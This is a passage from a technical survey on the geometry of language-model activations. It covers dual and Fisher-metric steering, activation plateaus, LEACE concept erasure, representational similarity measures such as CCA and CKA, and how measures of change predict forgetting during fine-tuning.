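In 2023, Park and other researchers proposed a *causal inner product* for language models, a single metric for the whole space. It was meant to supply directions that change one concept without changing others. As Park and colleagues now describe it, adding a male-to-female direction might change the score difference between "king" and "queen" but not between "king" and "King".

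They now consider this test too weak, because a model's behaviour depends on probabilities. Suppose "king", "King" and "the" all have a score of 0, so each has probability 1/3. Raising the score of "the" to 2 leaves the score difference between "king" and "King" at 0 but lowers the probability of each to 0.11.

The newer approach starts from the KL divergence. As before, let λ be the final activation and w_t the row of the output matrix for token t. The softmax gives

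p_t = exp(w_t'λ − A(λ))

where A(λ) is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The gradient of A is the average row under the model's prediction. Park and colleagues call this average φ(λ), the *dual coordinate* of λ. For a move from λ₀ to λ, the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probability of token t is w_t'(λ₀ − λ) + A(λ) − A(λ₀). Averaging over tokens under the old prediction gives the KL divergence:

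A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)'(λ − λ₀)

This is the height of A at λ above its tangent at λ₀, which is called a *Bregman divergence*. Here it is exact for steps of any size.

We can now look for the λ that has the smallest KL divergence from λ₀ among those with β'λ = c, where β is a probe. The gradient of the divergence is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), and at the minimum it has to be a multiple of β:

φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

*Dual steering* follows this equation. It adds the probe β to the dual coordinate φ, then finds the activation that has the new dual coordinate. The two can be added because φ is an average of readout rows, so it transforms like a probe when the coordinates change. For a very small step Δλ, φ changes by about HΔλ, where H is the covariance of the rows from the previous section. The step is therefore proportional to H⁻¹β, which is the shortest edit under the metric M = H.

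Euclidean and dual steering can give different edits, even in a model with three tokens. Let the unembedding rows for "father", "mother" and "friend" be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let the starting activation λ₀ be (−2, 0). The probe (1, 0) gives the log odds of "mother" against "father", which we want to raise from −2 to 2. Euclidean steering adds (4, 0), while dual steering adds (4, −2).

| Token | Before | After Euclidean steering | After dual steering |
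|---|---|---|---|
| father | 78.7% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| mother | 10.7% | 46.8% | 78.7% |
| friend | 10.7% | 46.8% | 10.7% |

Both edits produce the same odds between "mother" and "father". The Euclidean edit is shorter (4, compared with 4.47 for the dual edit), but it more than quadruples the probability of "friend" and has a larger KL divergence (1.67, compared with 1.36).

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering preserves unrelated predictions in this way under two assumptions. First, the probe must give the concept's probability correctly for every activation. Second, the vocabulary must consist of neutral tokens such as "friend" and pairs such as "father" and "mother" that differ only in the concept, and the odds must be the same within every pair. The KL divergence is then the sum of the change within pairs, weighted by the pairs' total probability before the edit, and the change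 in everything else. The target fixes the first part, so minimizing the total minimizes the second. This argument doesn't work for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, because the weight is then the pairs' total probability after the edit, which an edit can reduce by moving probability to neutral tokens.

Dual steering was tested on the language model Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb inflection and English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches text to images. When both methods raised the target concept to the same probability, dual steering preserved the total probability of the concept pairs, the distribution over all other items and the ranking of unrelated items better than Euclidean steering did. In one test, the text "a photo of one cat" was steered from cat to dog. Partway along, Euclidean steering made an image containing both animals the most likely match, while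 dual steering moved probability directly from cat images to dog images.

The paper's main comparison steers along a difference between mean dual coordinates, which is the same type of object as a probe. When Park and colleagues instead used the difference between mean activations, which is a displacement, Euclidean steering kept the pairs' total probability roughly constant for several concepts. It also did well on the off-target divergence, although the ranking of unrelated items could still shift. Using a probe-type vector as a displacement therefore seems to account for some of the damage Euclidean steering does.

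The practical method also departs from the theorem. If the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the matrix H contains almost no variation between male and female words, and the small-step equation has no usable solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the identity to H, which makes the result depend on coordinates, as damping did in the previous section. A real probe is also unlikely to be exact for every activation, though dual steering still did better in their tests when the probe was imperfect.

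### Steering at intermediate layers

Engineers usually steer well before the final layer. FishBack, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the shortest-edit formula at these earlier layers, using the damped pullback metric G = J'HJ as M, and carries the probe back through the network to get q = J'β. It takes a step, recomputes q and G at the new activation, and repeats until the concept reaches its target probability. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, it approximates G with 50 directions and keeps the Jacobian J fixed between steps.

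Wang and colleagues used three verb concepts: third person ("run" to "runs"), progressive ("running") and past tense. They steered each prompt to four target probabilities between 0.3 and 0.9 and compared methods only where both reached the same target. They scored each method by its off-target KL divergence, computed over tokens outside the verb pairs. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's score to FishBack's, with the percentage of cases where FishBack had the lower score in brackets. It covers the four tested layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

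| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (68.7) | 2.22 (69.0) | 1.77 (71.3) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (93.9) | 3.50 (84.5) | 2.93 (85.0) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80.1) | 3.08 (77.9) | 3.61 (87.6) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87.2) | 2.20 (71.1) | 1.93 (70.3) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81.0) | 2.75 (76.6) | 2.11 (74.5) |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 (63.5) | 1.64 (64.3) | 1.49 (66.9) |
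| FishBack with M = I | 1.30 (80.1) | 1.79 (70.3) | 2.45 (86.7) |

The last row is the most informative about metrics because only the metric changes. On GPT-2 Small, replacing G with the identity raised the off-target divergence by a median of 30 per cent. Much of the factor of 6.52 over ActAdd must therefore come from other differences, such as the choice of vector and the repeated recomputation. On Qwen3-8B, the identity version did worse relative to FishBack than CAA did, even though CAA adds a fixed difference of means. The two comparisons cover different cases, but the result is consistent with the point that a difference of means is not a probe with a Euclidean metric.

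FishBack also did worse than CAA in about three out of ten cases on every model. The score somewhat favours FishBack, since the method minimizes a KL divergence and the test measures one. Three verb inflections are also a narrow sample of concepts. Wang and colleagues reply that, under the second-order model, a Euclidean step can't produce a smaller KL divergence for the same change in any concept. This follows from the ratio derived above, but it doesn't show how much smaller FishBack's divergence is for a concept such as honesty, or over a long generated text.

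G's eigenvalues are very uneven in these models. Wang and colleagues use their spread to estimate how many directions have a substantial effect on the output. On GPT-2 Small, the median estimate ranged from 18 to 131 out of 768, depending on the layer. In the 8-billion-parameter models, it was between three and six out of 4,096, within the 50 directions that the approximation keeps.

In the deepest layers tested on the larger models, about three quarters of the way through, replacing G with the identity no longer made a significant difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the metric being more even there. Compared with the early layer, the ratio of G's largest to smallest eigenvalue was about 40 times lower in Qwen3-8B and three times lower in Llama-3-8B. But in Llama-3-8B the ratio was almost as low at layer 16 (4,000) as at layer 24 (3,900), and layer 16 still showed a gain from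 using G. Unevenness alone therefore doesn't explain where the gain disappears. The spread of the probe across G's eigenvectors tracked the gain more closely in the deepest layers, with a rank correlation of 0.50 in Llama-3-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B.

Picozzi found the quadratic formula accurate for small edits, then used a damped version of the cost ratio to predict, before steering, how much more a Euclidean step would disturb the output than a step chosen with G. Across 3,515 measurements on 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted disadvantage was 0.967. The prediction became less accurate as edits grew. The average ratio was 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 at three increasing edit sizes, so at the largest size the Euclidean step's disadvantage was about a quarter smaller than predicted.

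When Picozzi recomputed the direction after each step, paths that used G accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than Euclidean paths to the same target. These factors are much larger than FishBack's, but they are based on the sum of all changes in the output from step to step, which is the quantity each step minimizes. FishBack's score covers only unrelated tokens at the end of the path.

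A metric computed for one prompt is of limited use for finding one steering vector that works on many prompts. Picozzi therefore averaged G over four reference prompts and learned a single edit from four others. Applied to eight new prompts, the edit moved the target in the intended direction on average in all 24 settings. It also changed continuations of the reference prompts about three to six times less than a Euclidean edit did.

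### Where local prediction stops

A metric computed at one activation applies only near that activation. Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, measured how far this region extends in GPT-2 Small by rotating early residual-stream activations toward random directions without changing their length. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a displacement of 68 per cent of the activation's length, and then rose. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no such plateau. A quadratic prediction from the middle of a plateau would miss the rise at its edge.

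Heimersheim also found that activations left the plateau sooner when he moved them toward another real activation than toward a random one. He took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to the directions it uses to represent features. In September 2024 he added a note that he was less confident in this result, though not in the plateaus, because Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, had found a flaw in the comparison. Each direction was a target activation minus the original one, so every edit also partly removed the original activation. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, real activations and random ones with matching covariance had nearly the same effect.

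At equal Euclidean length, random directions drawn with the covariance of real activations changed the output much more than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Mahalanobis distance would not correct for this difference, because it counts movement as short in directions where the data vary widely, and the model responded more strongly to directions that follow the data's variation.

A commenter on Heimersheim's report suggested that plateaus exist because a model that predicts well must give similar answers for similar inputs, so its outputs should be stable around real activations. Heimersheim agreed that this was a reasonable expectation, but replied that it doesn't explain how the network achieves the stability.

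Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the mechanism behind activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They moved gradually between the activations of two prompts that differed only in their last token. Each additional layer between the edit and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The size of the MLP blocks' Jacobians rose sharply at the boundary.

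The pullback metric contains these Jacobians, so a value computed at the start of a path can be far too low at a boundary. FishBack addresses this on GPT-2 Small by recomputing G along the path, but the approximation for larger models keeps J fixed and could miss such a boundary. Over long steps, the chosen direction may remain more accurate than the predicted KL divergence. In a small artificial model, Wang and colleagues took steps that were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range over which their KL formula is guaranteed, and the chosen direction still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact best one.

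Even a metric fitted to the edge of a plateau may be slightly wrong. Under any metric M, the points at a fixed distance from an activation form an ellipse in each plane through it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tested this shape by moving activations along combinations of two directions and recording where the output began to change. The paper scales each axis so that the edge lies at 1, then fits the curve |x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1, where p = 2 corresponds to the ellipse. The average exponent was 2.42 for differences between contrasting prompts, 2.28 for directions from sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into candidate features) and 2.21 for directions found by searching for large effects, compared with 2.03 to 2.05 for control directions.

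With an exponent of 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions reaches the edge at a length only 6 per cent greater than the ellipse predicts. This error would grow with more directions, reaching about 49 per cent for an equal mixture of 100 if the same rule held. The paper presents the result as evidence that models suppress noise between features, but notes that plateaus may have another cause. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports that three models also respond much more strongly to contrastive directions than to random ones. This unequal sensitivity is compatible with a quadratic metric, so only the shape of the boundary is evidence against one.

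### Why the smallest erasure does not depend on the metric

Concept erasure changes activations so that a concept is no longer detectable. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, require that no linear classifier can predict a label Z from the edited activations better than a constant guess. They prove that this holds exactly when every coordinate of the edited activation has zero covariance with Z. Among the linear maps P that achieve this on centred data, the same one minimises the average squared edit length, E[(PX − X)'M(PX − X)], for every metric M, where X is the original activation.

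The proof is short. If M is diagonal with entries m_i, the average squared length is

Σ m_i E[((PX)_i − X_i)²]

Only row i of P affects coordinate i of the edited activation, and the constraint applies to each coordinate separately, so the problem splits into one problem per coordinate. The weight m_i multiplies the entire objective of problem i, so it can't change the solution. If M is not diagonal, we can rotate the coordinates to make it diagonal. The weights again have no effect, and the remaining Euclidean problem has the same solution in the rotated and original coordinates.

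For a single label, let s be the covariance of X with Z and let p = Σ⁻¹s. The solution is

P = I − sp'/(p's)

With two classes, s points along the difference between their mean activations, so it is a displacement, while p is a probe. The map uses p to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts a multiple of s. Each vector has the right type for its role, and M does not appear in the map.

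Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates, X₁ and X₂ = X₁ + Z, where X₁ and the label Z are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting X₂ to zero erases the label with an average squared edit of 2, while replacing X₂ with X₁ erases it with an average of only 1. Doubling the weight of the second coordinate in the squared distance doubles both averages, so replacing X₂ with X₁ is still the smaller edit.

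The steering constraint q'd = r restricts only a weighted sum of the coordinates of d, so if the metric heavily penalizes movement in one coordinate, another can supply the required change. In erasure, no coordinate can compensate for another, since a classifier might use any one of them. If erasure only had to remove the concept from one fixed readout q, coordinates could compensate for one another again. Each activation would need an edit that changes q'h by a set amount, and the smallest such edit would again be proportional to M⁻¹q.

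Ordinary projection, which removes the component along a steering vector, is not generally the smallest erasure. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that it agrees with LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. The paper also extends LEACE from erasing a concept to swapping it with its opposite. The covariance with Z must then change sign instead of becoming zero, and the solution subtracts twice as much as LEACE does. The paper derives this solution for Euclidean length, but the constraint, like LEACE's, applies to each coordinate separately, so the same proof shows that it is the smallest edit under every M. The smallest steering edit can therefore be the same under every metric if the target is a covariance for every coordinate instead of a single probe value.

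This independence applies to the average squared length of the edits over a dataset, not to the length of each edit. P also depends on the dataset through s and Σ. The smallest average edit can still make some activations longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing P with an ordinary orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. Orthogonality and total variance both depend on Euclidean length, so the modified method depends on coordinates whenever it uses the mixture.

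## What should a comparison of two networks' representations ignore?

Researchers also compare separate networks, such as two trained from different random starting weights, to find out whether they learned to represent inputs in the same way. They run the networks on the same n inputs and record the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. Subtracting Y from X is not very informative, because the fifth unit of one network has no special relation to the fifth unit of the other. A useful comparison has to ignore some differences, and its result depends heavily on which ones. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that widely used measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations.

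*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines two representations as equivalent if a transformation from a chosen set turns one into the other. A measure should then give two representations a perfect score if and only if they are equivalent. Researchers usually choose reorderings of the units, rotations (including reflections), multiplication by one positive number, all invertible linear maps, or the addition of a constant vector. An *affine* map combines the last two.

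### Three measures

In the formulas below, every column of X and Y has mean zero, which removes any constant vector. ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A, and ‖A‖_* is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which A stretches space along perpendicular directions.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units in one network and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the smaller network has p units, the average squared correlation is

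CCA = ‖Q_Y'Q_X‖² / p, where Q_X = X(X'X)^(−1/2)

and Q_Y has the same form. Q_X is a whitened version of X, up to a constant. An invertible linear map of X can only rotate Q_X, so CCA ignores all such maps.

*Orthogonal Procrustes* rotates Y to bring it as close to X as possible and reports the remaining distance:

min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖X'Y‖_*

This distance ignores rotations. It also ignores uniform scale if each matrix is first divided by its norm.

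*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) needs no alignment step. It compares XX' and YY', the two tables of inner products between inputs, and can be computed as

CKA = ‖Y'X‖² / (‖X'X‖ ‖Y'Y‖)

Rotating the units leaves both tables unchanged, and a uniform scale cancels in the fraction. Stretching some units more than others changes the result.

The two-unit network and its rescaled copy show the difference. On the dataset used earlier, where the hidden values have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the centered activations are (±1, ±2) in the original and (±10, ±0.2) in the copy. So X'X has 4 and 16 on its diagonal, Y'Y has 400 and 0.16, and Y'X has 40 and 1.6. This gives

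CKA = (40² + 1.6²) / (√(4² + 16²) × √(400² + 0.16²)) ≈ 0.24

Whitening turns every entry in both networks into ½ or −½, with the same signs, so Q_Y'Q_X is the identity and CCA is 2/2 = 1. The networks compute the same function, but only CCA gives them a perfect score.

CCA can also give a perfect score to networks that behave differently. Suppose we multiply the first hidden value by 10 but leave the readout weights at (1, 1). For the input (1, 2), the output rises from 3 to 12, but CCA is still 1 because it uses only the activations, not the readout weights. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises this concern about batch normalization, which rescales units and so changes what the network does.

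### Shape metrics

CCA and CKA don't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance between networks A and C can be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This can make the results of clustering networks misleading. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) constructs measures that do satisfy it by taking the smallest distance or angle over a group of allowed alignments, all of which must preserve length. Allowing stretching would make distances collapse, as they did between orbits of weights.

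Williams and colleagues therefore align only by rotating or reordering, and deal with stretching beforehand by partly whitening the activations:

X_α = X(αI + (1 − α)(X'X)^(−1/2))

The distance is the angle that remains between X_α and Y_α after the best rotation:

θ_α = arccos(‖X_α'Y_α‖_* / (‖X_α‖ ‖Y_α‖))

With α = 1 there is no whitening, so only rotations and uniform scaling leave the angle unchanged. With α = 0 whitening is complete, so every invertible linear map leaves the angle unchanged, and its cosine is the average canonical correlation. The angle between the two-unit network and its rescaled copy is 62 degrees at α = 1, 55 at α = 0.5, 32 at α = 0.1 and 0 at α = 0.

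Intermediate values of α reduce the influence of stretching without removing it. They also make the angle depend on the overall scale of the activations, since only the unwhitened part of X_α grows with that scale.

Yao and colleagues classify other common quantities in the same way, by the largest set of changes that leaves each one fixed. The table summarizes their classification.

| Changes that leave the quantity fixed | Quantities |
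|---|---|
| Any affine map | Exact rank, span, overlap of subspaces, CCA |
| Rotations, one common scale, constant shifts | Angles between directions, leading principal subspace, effective rank, intrinsic dimension, linear CKA, nearest-neighbor agreement |
| Rotations, constant shifts | Norms, distances, size of a steering edit, Procrustes distance, reconstruction loss |
| Reorderings and sign flips of a learned dictionary's features | Sparsity penalty on those features |

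In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the quantities in the first two rows don't depend on the choice of coordinates. For queries and keys, this is true only of those in the first row.

Preprocessing can also remove an invariance. SVCCA, a popular variant of CCA, first discards the smaller principal components, the directions along which the activations vary least. Stretching the activations can change which directions those are, so SVCCA, unlike CCA, does not ignore every linear map.

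### The case against ignoring every linear map

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a measure should ignore rotations and uniform scale but not other linear maps. In support, they first prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every pair of full-rank representations the same score.

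When there are as many units as inputs, X and Y are square and invertible, so A = X⁻¹Y is also invertible, and XA = Y. A measure that ignores A must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third representation. If there are more units than inputs, we can add rows to both matrices until they are square and repeat the argument. For example, with 1,000 texts and layers of 4,096 units, CCA would almost always be 1, whatever the two models had learned.

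More data solves this problem, but some convolutional networks have layers with more units than their training sets have images. Comparing such layers could take more examples than training did, which Kornblith and colleagues find odd.

Their second argument is that a measure ignoring stretching discards something that affected how the network learned. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes the order of learning and, if training stops early, the solution. Rotations have no such effect when the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction.

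They also argue that the relative sizes of directions are consistent across networks and useful. Networks trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had similar large principal components. Distances between activations are also a good practical measure of how alike two images look.

Suppose each of two networks has two uncorrelated directions with variances 99 and 1, and the networks share only one direction. CCA is 0.5 whichever direction they share, while CKA is 0.9999 if they share the high-variance direction and 0.0001 if they share the low-variance one. If the low-variance direction is mostly noise, CKA is the more sensible measure. But if the readout amplifies that direction, as in the rescaled two-unit network, CKA gives almost no weight to something the network relies on.

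Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether each measure could match each layer of one network with the same layer of another trained from a different initialization. CKA did this reliably, but the CCA-based measures did not.

More recent work supports the view that the coordinates of training carry information. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, tracked how the covariance of a layer's activations moved during training, using a distance that ignores rotations and overall scale but not stretching. When the covariance took a more roundabout path, the network's representations responded differently to further training and to small weight changes, even after accounting for task complexity. The distance between the start and end of the path did not predict these differences. The result is about the training process, which Kornblith and colleagues want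 a measure to reflect, but it doesn't show that the same distances describe the finished function.

### The case for ignoring them

On the opposing side, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) considers CCA especially suitable for neural networks because a layer's activations typically pass through an affine map before anything else uses them. That map could undo any stretching of the activations.

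At the final layer, a stronger version holds. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate a known result about models that apply a softmax to the products of a final activation λ(x) and readout rows w_t. For any token t and a fixed reference token 0,

ln p_t(x) − ln p_0(x) = (w_t − w_0)'λ(x)

If two models give the same probabilities for every input, the right-hand sides must also agree. Choose as many tokens as λ has dimensions, so that the differences w_t − w_0 are linearly independent, and stack them as the rows of a matrix L. For the second model, the same tokens give a matrix L̃. Then Lλ(x) = L̃λ̃(x), and so

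λ(x) = L⁻¹L̃λ̃(x)

When two models behave identically, their final activations differ by one linear map, the same for every input. This map is invertible if both models use all their dimensions. A measure that doesn't ignore invertible linear maps can therefore score two models as different even when their outputs are the same. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the one right measure, and the result covers only the final layer.

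The two sides are partly answering different questions. For networks trained in the same way, Kornblith and colleagues offer some of the evidence of stability across training runs that Yao and colleagues ask for. That evidence supports using CKA to test whether training leads to similar representations. It doesn't support using CKA when someone has rescaled one of the networks after training, or to test whether two networks compute the same thing.

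In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make the choice of what to ignore depend on what will read the representation. Two representations can differ for a readout that can only rotate its input but be equivalent for one that can apply any linear map. They also prove that two representations with the same information about the input support every task equally well, but that the converse fails. For example, one network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may keep the background color while another discards it, and both can still classify perfectly.

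Even a comparison that ignores every linear map can pick up differences that don't affect a task. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four ReLU units that encode a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ. A suitable linear readout recovers the input exactly for every φ. Yet the inner product between the activations for two perpendicular inputs is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. CKA uses these inner products, so it can report a difference between codes that serve the task equally well.

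CCA doesn't fully solve this problem. For the four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the activations span four dimensions when φ is 0 but only three when φ is 45 degrees, so no invertible linear map turns one code into the other.

### Neighbors and component counts

Function-preserving stretching can change the results of a search for the most similar examples, a common use of activations. In Cain's experiments on the handwritten-digit network, the stretch that moved cosine similarities by 0.13 on average also changed the lists of each activation's ten nearest neighbors. The *Jaccard overlap* between the old and new lists, which is the number of shared neighbors divided by the number on either list, averaged 0.72. That corresponds to replacing about 1.6 of the ten neighbors, or 16 per cent of each list. Cain describes this as roughly 28 per cent of neighbors changing, but that figure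 is the share of all neighbors on either list that appear on only one.

In a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the average cosine changed by only 0.05, but the overlap was again 0.72. Cain then varied the strength of the stretch. A pure rotation had no effect. When the most stretched direction grew 20 times as much as the least stretched, the overlap fell to 0.63, or about 2.3 replaced neighbors out of ten. Cain chose these stretches and inserted them into the networks, so the results measure how sensitive neighbor lists are to stretching, not how much they vary between normally trained models.

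Rotations can also cause problems for methods that treat each coordinate separately. Karasan examined *parallel analysis*, which estimates how many principal components of a dataset are real. It shuffles each column of the activation matrix separately to destroy the correlations between columns, then keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances 4 and 1. Shuffling doesn't change these variances, so the largest component has variance 4 before and after, and the method keeps no components. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees doesn't change the shape of the data, and the largest component still has variance 4. But each new coordinate has variance 2.5, and the two are now correlated. Shuffling removes that correlation, so with enough data the largest shuffled component has a variance of about 2.5, and the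 method keeps one component.

Karasan applied the method to a system that judges whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The system uses parallel analysis to choose a subspace of the passage's activations, measures how much of the answer's activations lies in it, and compares the score with a threshold. The test covered five language models and three collections of questions. For each model, Karasan drew five rotations of the residual stream that the model's weights can absorb, which gave 75 comparisons.

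In the median comparison, the rotation changed the component count for 79 per cent of passages and the system's decision for 26 per cent. Most changes in the count were small, with a median of 2 from a typical count of 39, but the decisions were still sensitive to them. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions, so the shuffling did not cause the changed decisions.

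Two alternative scores, which use only inner products between activations, changed by less than one part in ten million and separated the two kinds of passage about as well. The dependence on coordinates therefore had no clear benefit here.

Karasan also proves that no other form of shuffling can fix the problem, because no procedure that uses only the activation matrix can preserve the distribution of values in every coordinate, rotate along with the data, and remove the correlations between coordinates at the same time. Drawing random data from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, for example, doesn't preserve the original distribution of values.

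### Similar outputs and dissimilar activations

The linear map between final activations exists when two models have exactly the same output probabilities, but real models never do. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two models whose outputs differ by no more than that and whose final activations are far from linearly related.

The KL divergence gives little weight to improbable outcomes, but the final activation has to encode their relative probabilities. Suppose that, for a picture of a dog, one model assigns probabilities of 0.999 to "dog", 0.0009 to "cat" and 0.0001 to "car", and a second model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the log odds of "cat" against "car" change from 2.2 to −2.2, so the two models place the picture on opposite sides of the boundary between cats and cars. If the probability of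 "dog" approaches 1 in both models while these log odds stay the same, the divergence approaches zero.

Nielsen and colleagues use this effect in their proof. They arrange activations in clusters, one per label, and build a second model with the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the readout rows makes both models more confident without moving the activations. In a numerical test, raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

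Something similar happened when they trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers whose final activations had only two dimensions. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other, between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is evidence that models with similar performance can have different representations, though the two models' outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of 1.13. Two dimensions leave little room for ten clusters, so larger models may be less prone to such reordering.

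A different distance between output distributions, when small enough, does guarantee similar final activations. It measures how much the models' rescaled log probabilities disagree across inputs, using the label with the largest disagreement, so an improbable label counts as much as a probable one. If this distance is ε and the activations have M dimensions, Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.0001 for 4,096. Their CIFAR-10 models were too far apart to meet this condition. In small artificial tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and also had more similar representations.

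Picozzi avoids the choice of activation coordinates by comparing outputs. Within each model, Picozzi computed the distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of texts in a shared set, defined as the length of the shortest path between them under the Fisher metric. Two models agree if they rank the pairs of texts in the same order from near to far. Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for outputs, 0.62 for mid-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. Randomly stretching the activations steadily lowered the activation correlations but left the output correlation unchanged.

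We should expect some agreement between outputs, since all the models learned to predict similar text, and Picozzi proves that these distances must converge as predictions improve. The gap between 0.88 and 0.62 also doesn't show how much of the disagreement between activations comes from coordinates, because mid-layer activations contain information that the next-token probabilities don't, and models may store it differently.

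### Does any measure win?

One can also judge the measures by whether they detect known differences. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tests 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can group networks by how they were trained: with partly random labels, with misleading shortcuts in the data, or with different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether layers further apart within a network receive lower similarity scores.

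No measure was best overall. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for graph networks. The best measure for vision models was the Jaccard overlap of nearest neighbors, which few researchers had used for this purpose. Normalized Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half.

Rankings also varied between tests of the same model. For BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in predictions but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. A good measure can still have a weak correlation, because two networks can make the same predictions from different representations, as the cat and dog classifiers above could.

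Two versions of Procrustes in ReSi isolate the effect of ignoring uniform scale, because they differ only in whether they first divide each matrix by its norm. In the random-label test on BERT, where a perfect score is 1, the version that ignores scale scored 0.49 and the one that keeps it scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations apparently carried information about how the networks were trained. On the same model, keeping the scale raised the score only from 0.43 to 0.52 in the shortcut test, and lowered it from 0.52 to 0.43 in the augmentation test.

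Klabunde and colleagues conclude that measures based on CCA generally did worse than those based on alignment, inner products or neighbors. This is only weak evidence against ignoring all linear maps, because the two CCA measures they tested, SVCCA and a weighted version called PWCCA, don't ignore all of them. Most of the benchmark's tests use only last-layer activations, and none rescale a network after training. The results support CKA as a first choice for comparing fine-tuned language models in the coordinates that training produced, but they don't show how CKA would perform after a compression tool stretched those coordinates.

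## Which measure of change best predicts a change in behaviour?

A measure of edit size is useful if it predicts something its user cares about. The most direct tests concern *forgetting*, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new task. Researchers fine-tune many copies of a model, measure in several ways how far each copy has moved from the original, and check which measure best predicts how much the copy forgot.

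### Fine-tuning and forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model, was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. A robot-control model was trained to pick up a can in a simulator, then tested on opening and closing drawers. RL left the old skills nearly unchanged, while SFT models that did equally well on the new task lost more of them.

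To look for a predictor, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs than large models allow, so they designed a small task called ParityMNIST. The network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They trained a small network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing, with an extra input that indicates the task. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

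This design separates success at the task from change in behavior. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2. A fine-tuned network that gives 0.96 to the label 0 and 0.01 to each of the other four is still always right, but the KL divergence from the original is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.96) + 0.8 ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 2.08

A network that keeps the original probabilities is also always right, and its divergence is zero.

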